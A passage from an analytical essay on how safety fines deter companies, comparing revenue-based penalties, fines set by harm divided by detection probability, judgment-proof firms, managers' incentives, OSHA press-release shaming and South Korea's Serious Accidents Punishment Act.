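These arguments about deterrence assume that large companies save more by neglecting safety, or that it takes a larger penalty to get their attention. Supporters rarely state the assumption about savings, but it can be written in Becker's terms. Let *R* be a company's revenue, and suppose that the penalty is a fixed share of it, *r* × *R*. If the saving from a violation is also a fixed share, *s* × *R*, the company complies when

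*p* × *r* × *R* > *s* × *R*, or *p* × *r* > *s*.

Revenue cancels out, so the same percentage deters companies of every size, provided that they face the same chance of paying.

The savings from a safety violation can plausibly grow in proportion to revenue when a company takes the same shortcut at hundreds of sites. A factory with $50 million in revenue saves $100,000, or 0.2 per cent of revenue, by leaving the guards off its presses. A company with 400 such factories has revenue of $20 billion and saves $40 million, also 0.2 per cent. If the chance of being penalised is 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed 2 per cent of revenue to outweigh the savings, which is more than $1 million for the single factory and more than $400 million for the large company.

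Even here, a fine set as a percentage of revenue may not be necessary. If inspectors penalise each factory separately, a fixed sum of just over $1 million per factory deters both companies. If they instead impose one penalty on the whole company as soon as they find one unguarded factory, *p*, the chance of being caught, rises to almost 1 for the large company, because it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught at each of its 400 factories. A penalty just above $40 million, or 0.2 per cent of its revenue, would then deter it.

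A single faulty valve is different if replacing it costs $50,000 at both the $50 million company and the $20 billion one. With *p* at 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed $500,000 in either case. That is 1 per cent of the smaller company's revenue and 0.0025 per cent of the larger one's. A penalty of 1 per cent would cost the larger company $200 million, 400 times what is needed to make replacing the valve worthwhile. Only the argument about attention could justify the difference, because perhaps nobody at the larger company with the power to replace the valve would notice a $500,000 penalty.

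Size can also affect which companies become liable. A senior official at the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, told The Korea Times that "the more work there is, the greater the likelihood of accidents". The Korean penalty applies only after three deaths in a year. Suppose one worker in 20,000 dies each year at every company, and the deaths are independent. A company with 1,000 workers would have three or more deaths about once in 50,000 years. One with 60,000 workers would have them in more than half of all years, though its workers are no less safe. The law also requires a safety violation, but a large company is far more likely to reach the threshold, and the ministry can then take 5 per cent of a larger profit.

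### An experiment with small and big businesses

*The effect of transparent unequal penalty rates on safety compliance* (Kogler, Olsen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people comply more when big businesses face a higher penalty rate. In the online experiment, 666 people in Britain played the owner of a toy manufacturer. In each of 18 rounds, they received an income, owed 20 or 40 per cent of it in safety costs, and decided how much of those costs to pay. The chance of an audit was 10, 15 or 20 per cent. One round, drawn at random, determined each participant's bonus.

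The researchers assigned participants at random to a small business or a slightly richer big one. Under the equal scheme, anyone caught paid a penalty of 50 per cent of the safety costs they had avoided. Under the unequal scheme, the rate was 50 per cent for small businesses and 150 per cent for big ones. Half of the participants knew only their own rate, and the others knew both.

Under the unequal scheme, big businesses paid about 11.5 percentage points more of their safety costs than small ones when participants knew only their own rate. The gap almost disappeared when participants knew both rates. Kogler and colleagues conclude that openness about unequal penalties can weaken their effect. However, the change in the gap was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.400). If openness had no effect, a change at least this large would arise by chance 40% of the time.

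Higher penalties look more effective when big businesses are compared with each other. By the study's estimates, tripling the rate raised their compliance from about 61 to 74 per cent when owners knew only their own rate, and from about 61 to 70 per cent when they knew both rates. These estimates are noisy, since compliance among small-business owners who knew only their own rate differed by about 5 points between the two schemes, even though they received the same information under both.

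The participants also behaved very differently from Becker's offender. Even with a 20 per cent chance of an audit and a 150 per cent penalty, the expected penalty was only 30 per cent of the money saved. Someone who cared only about money would have paid nothing for safety in any round, but the participants paid roughly two-thirds of what they owed.

The experiment provides some evidence that people respond to a higher penalty rate, but little evidence about penalties based on revenue. The penalty depended on the safety costs avoided, which were always a share of income, so savings grew with the business by design. The big businesses' average income was only a third higher than the small ones'. Each participant both made the decision and bore the penalty, whereas in a company a plant manager can make the decision and shareholders can bear the penalty. The average payment for taking part was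 £6.18. Kogler and colleagues acknowledge that the results may apply more to individuals with different incomes than to companies of different sizes.

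## The case for setting fines by harm and the chance of being caught

Many economists who study law start with the damage a violation does and look for the fine that would make a company treat that damage as its own cost. They would leave the company's size out of the calculation.

### Harm divided by the chance of a penalty

Let *H* be the expected harm from a violation, meaning the damage in money multiplied by the chance that it happens. If a company always had to pay *H*, it would commit the violation only when it saved more than *H*. Because authorities catch only some violations, what counts is the expected penalty, *p* × *F*. It equals the harm when

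*F* = *H* ÷ *p*.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham, who also wanted every fine adjusted to the offender's wealth.

Take a hazard with an expected harm of $10 million and a one-in-five chance of a penalty. The fine should be $10 million ÷ 0.2 = $50 million. Any company that can pay it then expects to lose $10 million by leaving the hazard in place, and will remove it if that costs less. A penalty of 1 per cent of revenue gives very different results:

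| Company | Revenue | Penalty at 1% | Expected penalty | Expected penalty ÷ harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $50 million | $500,000 | $100,000 | 0.01 |
| Medium | $1 billion | $10 million | $2 million | 0.2 |
| Very large (Walmart) | $713 billion | $7.13 billion | $1.43 billion | 143 |

The small company would leave the hazard in place if removing it cost more than $100,000, while Walmart would have reason to spend up to $1.43 billion to remove the same hazard. A penalty of one per cent of revenue is right only for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

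Too large a fine can do harm even when companies obey the law, because authorities make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell point out that companies may take excessive precautions, or give up a useful activity, for fear of being fined by mistake.

Becker's condition for compliance depends on what the company saves, which officials seldom know. Under the harm rule they don't need to know it, because the company itself compares the saving with the expected fine. If a precaution costs $30 million and would prevent $10 million of expected harm, the company will go without it and pay the fine when caught. Economists usually accept that result, reasoning that the money could do more good elsewhere. But the formula treats the fine as a price, so it provides no answer to a trade unionist who objects that safety is a duty.

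The theory also allows a company's size to affect the fine more than its supporters tend to mention. If the authority can choose how often to inspect, a $500 million fine with a 2 per cent chance of paying it deters as well as a $50 million fine with a 20 per cent chance, and inspections cost less. By this reasoning, the authority should set the fine at the most the offender can pay, which is higher for a richer offender. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons to set lower fines, including public dislike of huge fines for minor offences.

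### What a death costs in rule-making and in enforcement

To use the formula, officials need a money value for deaths. American agencies already use one to decide whether a new safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose 10,000 workers each face a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed at work, and each earns $900 extra for taking that risk. On average, one of them will die, and together they receive $9 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It reflects how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept for certain death. Researchers estimate it mostly from the higher wages in dangerous jobs, after allowing for other differences between jobs and workers.

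The value assigned to a death can decide whether a safety rule is issued. In the 1980s the White House budget office rejected an OSHA rule on labelling dangerous chemicals because its costs seemed to exceed its benefits. At the time, agencies valued a death by the compensation courts awarded to families. The government asked the economist W. Kip Viscusi to settle the dispute, and he used the value of a statistical life instead. The estimated benefits rose about tenfold, and OSHA issued the rule.

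Viscusi, in *The Fatal Failure of the Regulatory State* (2018), found that agencies can value a life 1,000 times more highly when they write rules than when they penalise violations that led to a death. He uses a round figure of $10 million for a life, while OSHA's maximum penalty for a serious violation was $7,000 until 2016. The 2026 maximum is $16,550, so the value of a life is still about 600 times the penalty, even without raising the $10 million for inflation.

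The gap is smaller at other agencies. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could cut a car's power and disable its airbags, but did not report the defect. In 2014 the road safety regulator fined it $35 million, the legal maximum. Investigators eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths, which makes the fine about $282,000 per death. Viscusi blames the legal maximums, most of which began as figures Congress chose about half a century ago without stating a method.

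His comparison counts only penalties, which is an important limitation in the largest disasters. BP paid about $85 million in OSHA penalties over Texas City, less than the $150 million that fifteen deaths would require at $10 million each, but it set aside more than ten times that for victims. His criticism applies better to ordinary workplace deaths, where the family usually cannot sue the employer.

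Viscusi would let OSHA fine a company up to $10 million for each death that a serious violation causes, and between $10 million and $100 million for each death from a wilful or repeated one. The higher range makes it possible to divide the $10 million by *p*, the chance of being caught. If a company conceals its violations so well that only one in ten such deaths leads to a penalty, the right amount is $10 million ÷ 0.1 = $100 million. He acknowledges that neither courts nor federal agencies have tied penalties to the chance of detection.

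At Clairton, where OSHA alleged serious violations and two workers died, the maximum fine would be $20 million if OSHA could show that the violations caused the deaths. That is about 170 times the proposed penalty and slightly more than the $19 million or so that auditors might consider important to US Steel's investors. A fine based on harm could therefore be large enough to get the attention of a large company's board without being tied to revenue. For Revoli, the contractor whose trench collapsed, one death from a wilful violation would add at least $10 million to a proposed penalty of $4.7 million, a total few local builders could pay.

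Viscusi's new maximums would apply only after a death. A company whose hazard has a one-in-ten chance of killing one worker would face an expected fine of $1 million and would spend up to that amount to remove the hazard. Polinsky and Shavell also consider fining the dangerous act, whether or not anyone is hurt. Suppose the $10 million of expected harm is a 10 per cent chance of a $100 million explosion. If the company is certain to be fined after an explosion, the fine has to be $100 million. If inspectors find one in five such hazards before they cause an explosion, a $50 million fine for the hazard deters equally well and is easier to pay.

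### How a revenue base distorts

The most detailed criticism of revenue as a penalty base comes from competition law. In *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013) examined fines for cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. The European Commission sets a starting amount of up to 30 per cent of a member's sales in the affected market and caps the final fine at 10 per cent of that company's worldwide revenue. Bageri and colleagues would base fines on the illegal profit or on the loss to customers.

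Bageri and colleagues found the widest differences in profit margins. Among companies that the Commission had caught in cartels, revenue was 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass and 117.4 times profit at Panasonic. A fine of 1 per cent of revenue would take about 6 per cent of a year's profit from Nippon Electric Glass and more than a whole year's profit from Panasonic. The researchers conclude that fines for the same offence and the same illegal gain could differ by a factor of 20. This illustration is rough because it uses each company's overall profit, which may not reflect what it gains from a cartel.

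Companies near the end of a supply chain tend to have low margins because their revenue includes everything they paid their suppliers. Safety fines based on revenue can therefore differ between companies with the same hazards. For example, two factories might have the same presses and number of workers, and each might add $10 million to the value of the metal it stamps. If one buys $5 million of steel and the other buys $85 million of silver, their revenues are $15 million and $95 million. A fine of 1 per cent of revenue for an unguarded press would be $150,000 for the first and $950,000 for the second, though a crushed hand is equally likely in both. South Korea avoids most of this difference by basing penalties on operating profit instead of sales.

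A penalty based on total revenue also weighs more on a company with many lines of business. If the steel factory's owner also sold $985 million of insurance, the fine for the press would rise from $150,000 to $10 million. The owner could avoid the larger fine by having a separate company with $15 million of revenue run the presses. Lawmakers can prevent that by counting the whole group's revenue, but then the insurance sales count again. Bageri and colleagues doubt that many companies yet choose their markets with fines in mind. Moving dangerous work to a subsidiary or contractor is easier than leaving a market, so the risk that companies reorganize to reduce their fines is probably greater for safety violations.

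They also found that a cartel that expects to lose a share of its revenue has a reason to sell less at a higher price, because lower revenue means a lower fine, but this effect hardly matters for safety. In their simulation, a 40 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent of revenue led the cartel to raise its price further, which reduced the benefit customers got from buying the product by another 11 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of losing 1 per cent of revenue, which is more typical of a safety penalty, the same equations give a reduction of less than a tenth of 1 per cent.

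A flat percentage also weakens the incentive to avoid worse offences. If any violation costs 1 per cent of revenue, a company that has already broken one rule saves nothing by avoiding a more serious breach. Polinsky and Shavell use the term "marginal deterrence" for the effect of setting higher fines for more harmful acts. The FCA's five levels of seriousness preserve this effect, but officials have to judge the harm to choose a level.

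### When officials know neither the harm nor the odds

Supporters of revenue-based penalties can reply that officials seldom know *H* or *p*, while anyone can look up revenue. For the $10 million hazard, the right fine is $50 million if *p* is 20 per cent, $100 million if it is 10 per cent and $500 million if it is 2 per cent. Inspectors have trouble estimating *p* because they don't know how many violations they missed. And deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of *p*, which may be quite different from the true value.

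Harm can be just as uncertain. The value of a statistical life gives a figure for one worker's death, but nobody has good statistics on how often a given kind of refinery explodes. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the expected harm from a dangerous act may be hard to calculate, and they see this as a reason to impose penalties only after harm occurs.

Bageri and colleagues think economists can now estimate a cartel's illegal profits well enough, and they note that American courts have to do so anyway to apply the legal maximum. Their argument is weaker for safety violations, because economists can compare a cartel's prices with prices in other years but have no such record for an accident that has not happened.

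Even so, the number of people exposed to a hazard is often a better substitute than revenue, because it is usually easy to count and more closely related to the harm. In the earlier example of fifteen workers on an unguarded roof, if each had a one-in-1,000 chance of being killed, the expected harm would be 15 × 0.001 × $10 million = $150,000. With a 10 per cent chance of a penalty, the fine should be $1.5 million. OSHA could charge that much only by treating each worker as a separate violation. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, but even if it were wrong by a factor of three, it would be a better guide than the roofer's sales.

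Revenue tracks harm better when the hazard is in the product a company sells. The more cars General Motors sold with the faulty switch, the more drivers were at risk, so revenue from those models would have tracked the harm fairly well, but revenue from all its other models would not have.

### When the right fine is more than the company has

In the example at the start of this section, the harm rule produced a fine of $50 million for a company with $50 million of annual sales. Suppose everything that company owns, after its debts, is worth $15 million. It cannot lose more than that, however large the fine, so its expected penalty is 0.2 × $15 million = $3 million, and it will not spend $4 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm.

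Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability exactly like one that causes $30,000. Such people and companies take too little care and engage in too many dangerous activities. An electricity company with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never have to pay more than its assets.

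The example of a plant that could cause a $100 million accident shows how an owner's assets affect the care it takes. The owner must pay for all the damage, up to the value of its assets, and can spend nothing, $2 million or $5 million on precautions. The last three columns give the owner's total expected cost, which is its spending on precautions plus the chance of an accident multiplied by what it would have to pay.

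| Spending | Chance of accident | Assets of $15 million | Assets of $50 million | Assets of $100 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $1.5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | 5% | $2.75 million | $4.5 million | $7 million |
| $5 million | 1% | $5.15 million | $5.5 million | $6 million |

The poorest owner does best by spending nothing on precautions, and the middle one by spending $2 million. Only an owner that could pay for the whole accident chooses to spend the $5 million. Shavell proved that, in general, an injurer with assets below some level takes no care, and that above that level care rises with assets.

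The problem is milder when a company that takes proper care owes nothing. An owner with $70 million of assets would spend $2 million on safety if it had to pay for every accident, for a total expected cost of $5.5 million. If spending $5 million on safety freed it from all liability, it would do so because that would be cheaper. Safety fines work similarly, since a company that follows the rules pays no fine. But they still fail with an owner that has only $15 million of assets.

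The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut butter contaminated with salmonella, which led to nine deaths and 22,000 illnesses. It filed for bankruptcy shortly after the recall. Viscusi reports that the Justice Department never sought a financial penalty from the company, presumably because of the bankruptcy, although three company officials went to prison.

The American law professor John Coffee described a "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick* (1981). When the chance of detection is low, the fine needed to deter can exceed what the company is able to pay. Even a fine the company can barely afford falls partly on people who had no part in the offence. Workers lose their jobs, suppliers and lenders go unpaid, and customers may face higher prices. A judge who foresees this may impose a smaller fine, which weakens deterrence if companies expect it.

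Coffee suggested that a convicted company hand over newly issued shares instead of cash. The existing shareholders would then own less of the company, but it would keep its cash for wages and suppliers. This could work for US Steel or BP but would hardly work for a family-owned builder, whose shares nobody else wants.

Bageri and colleagues are less worried about bankruptcy, because new owners can buy a bankrupt company and keep it running, and the threat of ruin deters others. They add that reducing fines to spare weak companies gives companies a reason to look weaker by borrowing more. These points have some force for a steelworks with valuable plant, which a buyer would probably reopen, but little for a contractor whose main asset is its owner's skill.

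A revenue-based penalty has the same problem. At 1 per cent of sales, the small company's fine is $500,000, which it can pay, but that is a hundredth of what the harm rule requires. A percentage high enough to deter would again produce a fine that the company can't pay.

### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Lawmakers can require companies that run dangerous businesses to have enough assets or insurance to cover the harm they might do. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may shut out companies whose work is worth the risk. Insurance helps most when the insurer can see how careful its customer is. An insurer can easily check whether a plant has installed a safety valve and charge less if it has. But the insurer may not be able to tell how well the plant trains its operators, and an insured plant has less reason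 to train them properly.

Regulators can instead require the precaution itself. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compared making companies pay for accidents with making them follow safety rules in advance. Companies usually know more than officials about their own risks and the cost of reducing them, which favours liability. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must visit careful and careless companies alike. Rules work better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a claim, for example because an illness appears only decades after exposure. Both problems apply to many industrial hazards.

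Suppose a regulator orders the owner with $15 million of assets to spend $5 million on precautions. If the plant may not open until an inspector has approved them, the owner's lack of money no longer weakens the incentive. If the regulator enforces the order only with a fine, the owner's limited assets matter again. With a 20 per cent chance of a penalty, the fine would have to exceed $25 million, which the owner doesn't have. With a 50 per cent chance, any fine above $10 million is enough, and the owner could pay that. Raising the chance of a penalty through more inspections can therefore deter a company that no increase in the fine would deter.

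A regulator may order the wrong precaution, or one that suits only some plants. Polinsky and Shavell add that a company that meets the standard does not pay for the harm it still causes, so its prices are too low and it produces too much. Shavell therefore favoured using rules and liability together. Even with both, the owner with $15 million bears only part of the remaining risk. After it spends the $5 million, there is still a 1 per cent chance of a $100 million accident, an expected harm of $1 million. The owner expects to pay $150,000 of that, and its workers and neighbours, or whoever compensates them, bear the other $850,000.

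## The case that publicity and personal liability deter more than the amount

Managers choose the risks but shareholders pay the fines, and neither Becker's inequality nor the harm rule accounts for this. Those who hold the third view conclude that the amount of a fine matters less than whether managers themselves could lose something, such as their reputation, their workers' goodwill or their freedom.

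### Managers choose the risk and shareholders pay

In the press factory, leaving the guards off saves $100,000 a year and the expected penalty is $50,000. If the plant manager's bonus is 10 per cent of the costs he saves, he earns $10,000 by leaving the guards off, and he keeps it even if inspectors fine the company. Tripling the fine to $1.5 million makes the violation a loss for the shareholders, but the manager still gains unless they notice and change his pay. A bonus for output also rewards neglecting safety, because stopping a line for repairs reduces production.

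Managers who change jobs every few years often have even less reason to spend money on safety. The valve that split at Clairton dated from 1953. Suppose an old valve has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, and the manager expects to move on in three years. The chance that it lasts until he leaves is 0.98³, or 94 per cent. His budget would pay for a new valve, but his successors would get most of the benefit. By the time DuPont settled over C8 in 2005, many of the managers who had known of the danger in 1981 had probably retired.

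Shareholders could address this by deducting fines from managers' bonuses. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) explains why they may not want to. In its model, revised in May 2026, a manager divides a company's limited resources between an activity that benefits society and one that harms it. The company pays the manager partly in shares and designs the contract to maximize its profit after fines. If the harmful activity is still profitable after fines, the best contract for shareholders can reward the manager for it.

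A large increase in fines generally reduces misconduct if the manager's contract stays the same. But Admati and colleagues show that the company can undo much or even all of this effect by rewriting the contract. They also find that a stricter policy, such as imposing fines at a lower level of misconduct, can increase the harm. Basing fines on the harm done instead of the illegal profit can also increase it.

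An obvious answer is to punish the manager. Since 2015, the US Department of Justice has pressed companies that want credit for cooperating to identify the individuals responsible. But a company can weaken a fine on a manager as well. Suppose the law also fines the plant manager $150,000, with the same 10 per cent chance. His expected loss is $15,000, more than his $10,000 bonus, so he fits the guards. The shareholders can then double his bonus rate to 20 per cent. He now gains $20,000 by leaving the guards off, and they still come out $30,000 ahead:

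$100,000 − $50,000 − $20,000 = $30,000.

A general reward for low costs is enough, so the contract need not mention guards. The company can also promise to pay the manager's fine, or buy insurance against it. A personal fine then works much like an addition to the company's fine. In this example, the shareholders could profit by compensating him unless his fine exceeded $500,000.

Prison is harder for a company to offset, since it can pay a manager more for taking the risk but cannot serve the sentence for him. The model is theoretical, covers only fines, and assumes that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable. It does not measure how often companies change contracts in this way. Admati and colleagues cite an earlier model of tax evasion, by Crocker and Slemrod, in which fines on managers generally deter better than fines on companies, even after companies adjust pay contracts.

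### Certainty against severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on punishment in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. He distinguished the chance of being caught from the chance of being punished once caught, because the evidence is mostly about the first, such as the effect of more police on the street. Lengthening already long prison terms seems to deter few further crimes.

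Most of this research concerns individuals and street crime, as Becker's estimates did. Executives may differ, because a first conviction can end their careers even if the sentence is short. That would make a short but likely sentence a stronger threat than a long but unlikely one.

Few managers know how often inspectors penalise other companies, so an authority might raise their estimate of *p* by telling them.

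### The effect of a press release on nearby workplaces

In January 2009, OSHA inspected a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. On 16 April it issued $73,275 in penalties and a press release that listed hazards such as missing guardrails and suggested the plant was not committed to protecting its workers. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

OSHA's regional offices had followed different policies on press releases, and some issued practically none. In May 2009, headquarters told them to issue a release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 in seven regions or $45,000 in the other three. OSHA did not announce the rule, so employers had no reason to bargain for a penalty just below the cutoff.

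The economist Matthew Johnson used this rule to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. Employers with penalties of $39,000 and $41,000 have probably behaved about equally badly and owe nearly the same amount, but only the second appears in a press release. If workplaces near the second employer become safer than those near the first, the likely cause is the publicity. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson found that these workplaces substantially improved their compliance and had fewer injuries.

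In the working-paper version, Johnson (2017) estimated that an OSHA press release led to 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73 per cent, at facilities in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Earlier research had found a smaller fall when OSHA inspected a facility itself. Johnson chose nearby facilities in the same sector because OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, which managers at those facilities were likely to read.

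Johnson calculated in the published study that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. In 2017 he had estimated "at least 40" and called that conservative. The figure depends on how many workplaces a release influences and how far away they are. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) quotes him as saying that "some assumptions" went into it, including about 311 inspections of other facilities in the same industry within 31 miles. Taken literally, 100 press releases would do as much as 21,000 inspections, more than a quarter of the 75,000 that OSHA and the state agencies carried out in 2016. The exact number is too uncertain to rely on, but even 40 inspections would be a large effect for one press release.

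Researchers can see violations only at facilities that OSHA inspects, and a press release might change which facilities those are by prompting more workers to complain. Johnson's result for injuries is less affected by this problem because he counted the inspections that OSHA makes after a death or another very serious accident, which depend much less on complaints. These inspections also fell among nearby facilities in the same sector.

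### Why employers responded

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared how their workers would respond. Workers who read about dangers at a similar plant may demand safer conditions or more pay, or leave. He cites an experiment by Viscusi and O'Connor in which workers who learned about the hazards of their jobs wanted higher wages and were more likely to quit. If 200 workers each get an extra $1,000 a year for doing dangerous work, the employer pays $200,000 a year, compared with a one-time penalty of $40,000 at the cutoff.

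Workers can press such demands more easily where unions are strong. Johnson measured union strength by the share of workers in a county who belonged to unions, and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which stops unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees. On both measures, facilities in areas with strong unions improved substantially after a press release, whether or not their own workers were unionized, while facilities in areas with weak unions did not improve.

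Managers might instead have learned from the newspaper that OSHA was active and raised their estimate of *p*. But managers in areas with weak unions could read the same news, and they did not respond. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because areas with strong unions may also have different industries or better local newspapers. The cutoff made it nearly random which employers got a press release, but not which areas had strong unions.

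The size of the fine cannot explain Johnson's result, since fines were almost the same on both sides of the cutoff. His study shows that publicity deters violations. But he did not compare a press release with a much larger fine, so the study does not show whether publicity deters more than, say, a tenfold increase in penalties.

When an agency issues press releases only for penalties above a cutoff, the amount also determines which employers get publicity. The median federal penalty for a worker's death in 2025 was $16,550, which would not have led to a press release under the 2009 rule unless the inspection produced other large penalties. A small employer whose $100,000 penalty fell to $30,000 after the 70 per cent size reduction would also have avoided a press release. An agency that cuts penalties but keeps such a cutoff therefore also loses some publicity.

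### South Korea's threat of prison

South Korea has tried to make executives themselves fear the law through its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect in January 2022. The English text in KLRI's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) requires the person in overall charge of a business to provide staff and money for safety, plan how to stop accidents from recurring and carry out officials' orders. These duties also cover contractors' workers where the company actually controls the site, which makes it harder to escape liability by outsourcing dangerous work.

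If a worker dies because an executive neglected these duties, the executive faces at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won. A judge may choose the fine alone, so the one-year minimum does not guarantee a prison sentence. The company faces a separate fine of up to 5 billion won and may owe victims up to five times their losses. The labour ministry can also publish the name of the workplace and the cause of the accident.

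A fall in deaths after 2022 would not by itself show that the Act worked, because deaths had been falling for two decades. South Korea had 15.56 fatal accidents per 100,000 workers in 2000 and 4.31 in 2021 (Kang, 2022, *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*). The 2021 rate was still about three times the 2018 rate of 1.46 in fifteen European Union countries.

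The Act applied at first to workplaces with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. Smaller ones were not covered until January 2024, which gave researchers a comparison group. In a 2026 paper in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Park, Woo and Lee compared the two groups from 2017 to 2023 using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the uncovered group from the change in the covered group. If the injury rate fell by 0.5 points in the covered group and by 0.4 in the uncovered group, the estimated effect of the Act would be a drop of only 0.1 points.

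Park and colleagues found no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths. Rates of occupational disease did fall significantly in construction, which they read as an early improvement. That result deserves some caution because they tested several outcomes across several industries, so one could look significant by chance, and because many occupational diseases take longer than two years to develop.

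Simple death counts point the same way. In 2023, 244 workers died at workplaces with 50 or more employees, 12 fewer than the year before (Kim, 2024, *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*). At smaller workplaces, which the Act did not yet cover, deaths fell by 34 to 354. Deaths fell 4.7 per cent in the covered group and 8.8 per cent in the uncovered one. A ministry official declined to credit the Act, and the ministry pointed to a construction slump in which new building starts fell by about a quarter.

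The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that the Act had none, especially when death counts are so small. The comparison may also understate the Act's effect, because smaller employers had known since 2021 that it would apply to them in 2024. If they began to prepare early, both groups became safer, and the comparison would leave out the improvement they shared.

### What happened to convicted executives

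On 15 October 2026 South Korea's labour ministry named 37 workplaces where convictions had become final in the first half of the year, after accidents that killed 38 workers. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports that one of the 39 convicted executives and managers went to prison. Another 36 received suspended sentences, so they stay free unless they offend again within a set period.

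The Korean news report *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* (장, 2026) gives the totals since the Act took effect. The last row of the table counts prison terms imposed by courts of first instance, including some that could still be appealed.

| January 2022 to June 2026 | People | Immediate prison | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final convictions of executives | 85 | 3 | 77 |
| Prison terms at first instance | 107 | 9 | 98 |

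Only five of the sixteen district courts that tried such cases sent anyone to prison. Company fines averaged 98 million won, about 2 per cent of the legal maximum.

The exceptions involved repeated or very large disasters. The shipbuilder Samkang S&C had fatal accidents in March 2021, April 2021 and February 2022. Its former chief executive went to prison for two years, and the company paid 2 billion won, then the largest fine under the Act, according to 경향신문's *작년 하반기 중대재해사업장 22곳…경영책임자 실형 1명* (2026). The fine was about 1.3 per cent of the company's 2024 revenue, a larger share than BP, Massey or DuPont paid in penalties.

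A fire at the battery maker Aricell killed 23 workers in June 2024. The trial court sentenced the chief executive to 15 years in prison. An appeal court cut the sentence to four years, partly because of settlements with the victims' families, and the Supreme Court upheld the shorter term on 20 October 2026 (Jung, 2026, *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*).

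A month later, a court gave the former chief executive of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel a two-year suspended sentence and fined the company 250 million won. 김 (2026), in *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*, reports that five workers had died at its Gunsan plant since the Act took effect, four of them within ten months. The executives must have known after the first death that they could face prosecution, yet the deaths continued. This is only weak evidence against specific deterrence, because it comes from one plant.

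### Why no clear effect appeared

It may be too early to judge. Park and colleagues' data end in 2023, and even by the end of 2025 courts had reached final convictions at only 44 workplaces, so executives in the study period were reacting to a threat that courts had barely begun to carry out. Kang Tae-sun, a professor of safety management, told Kim's newspaper that two years might be too short, and that the Act may have kept deaths from rising as employment recovered after the pandemic.

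Later figures will be hard to interpret. The record low of 253 deaths in the first half of 2026 fits a delayed effect, but it also followed a long slump in construction, and Financial News (2026) notes that the government had stepped up inspections of building sites. Since January 2024, the Act has covered all workplaces with at least five employees, so researchers have lost most of their comparison group.

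Unions blame lenient sentences. After the Aricell ruling, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions said companies would learn that they could settle with families after an accident instead of investing in safety, according to 최 (2026), in *양대노총 '아리셀 대표 징역 4년' 확정에 "잘못된 사법적 신호"*. The numbers partly support this argument. In 2022 and 2023, 500 workers died at workplaces with 50 or more employees. Even if all three executives in prison were there because of those deaths, only one executive would have been imprisoned for every 167 deaths. At that rate, an executive who put the chance of a death at his company at 1 per cent a year would face roughly a one-in-17,000 chance of prison. The threat of prison is clearly remote, even allowing for cases still in the courts and deaths that involve no offence by an executive.

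Light sentences are a weaker explanation for what happened in 2022 and 2023, because executives then had few rulings to go by and may have expected much harsher ones. They matter more for future deterrence. In September 2026, the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered a draft that would set the basic range for a fatal accident at 18 months to four years, with up to 15 years in the worst cases. The commission has not said when it will adopt the draft. Korean judges can suspend prison terms of up to three years, so an executive could still avoid prison under most of the basic range.

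Companies may also have responded by protecting their executives instead of their workers. The Act's duties concern management systems, so a company can prepare a defence by documenting its budgets and procedures. According to Kim, the share of workplaces carrying out risk assessments rose from 33.8 per cent in 2019 to 71.8 per cent in 2023. Some of these assessments must have led to repairs, and others may have produced only paperwork. To find out how much of each there was, researchers would need to compare companies' spending on lawyers and documents with their spending on equipment and training.

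Finally, threatening executives may not prevent many accidents. Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, used game theory to show that stricter liability for executives does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that its effect depends on how much control executives have over workers. A chief executive can buy safety harnesses for every building site but may have little influence over whether a subcontractor's crew wears them when working to a tight deadline.

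The study's timing and the small number of deaths are enough to explain why Park and colleagues found no clear effect, so their result does not show that personal liability fails to deter violations. But if the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, a law that allows prison sentences but seldom leads to them should not deter much in later years either.

### Where each approach might fail

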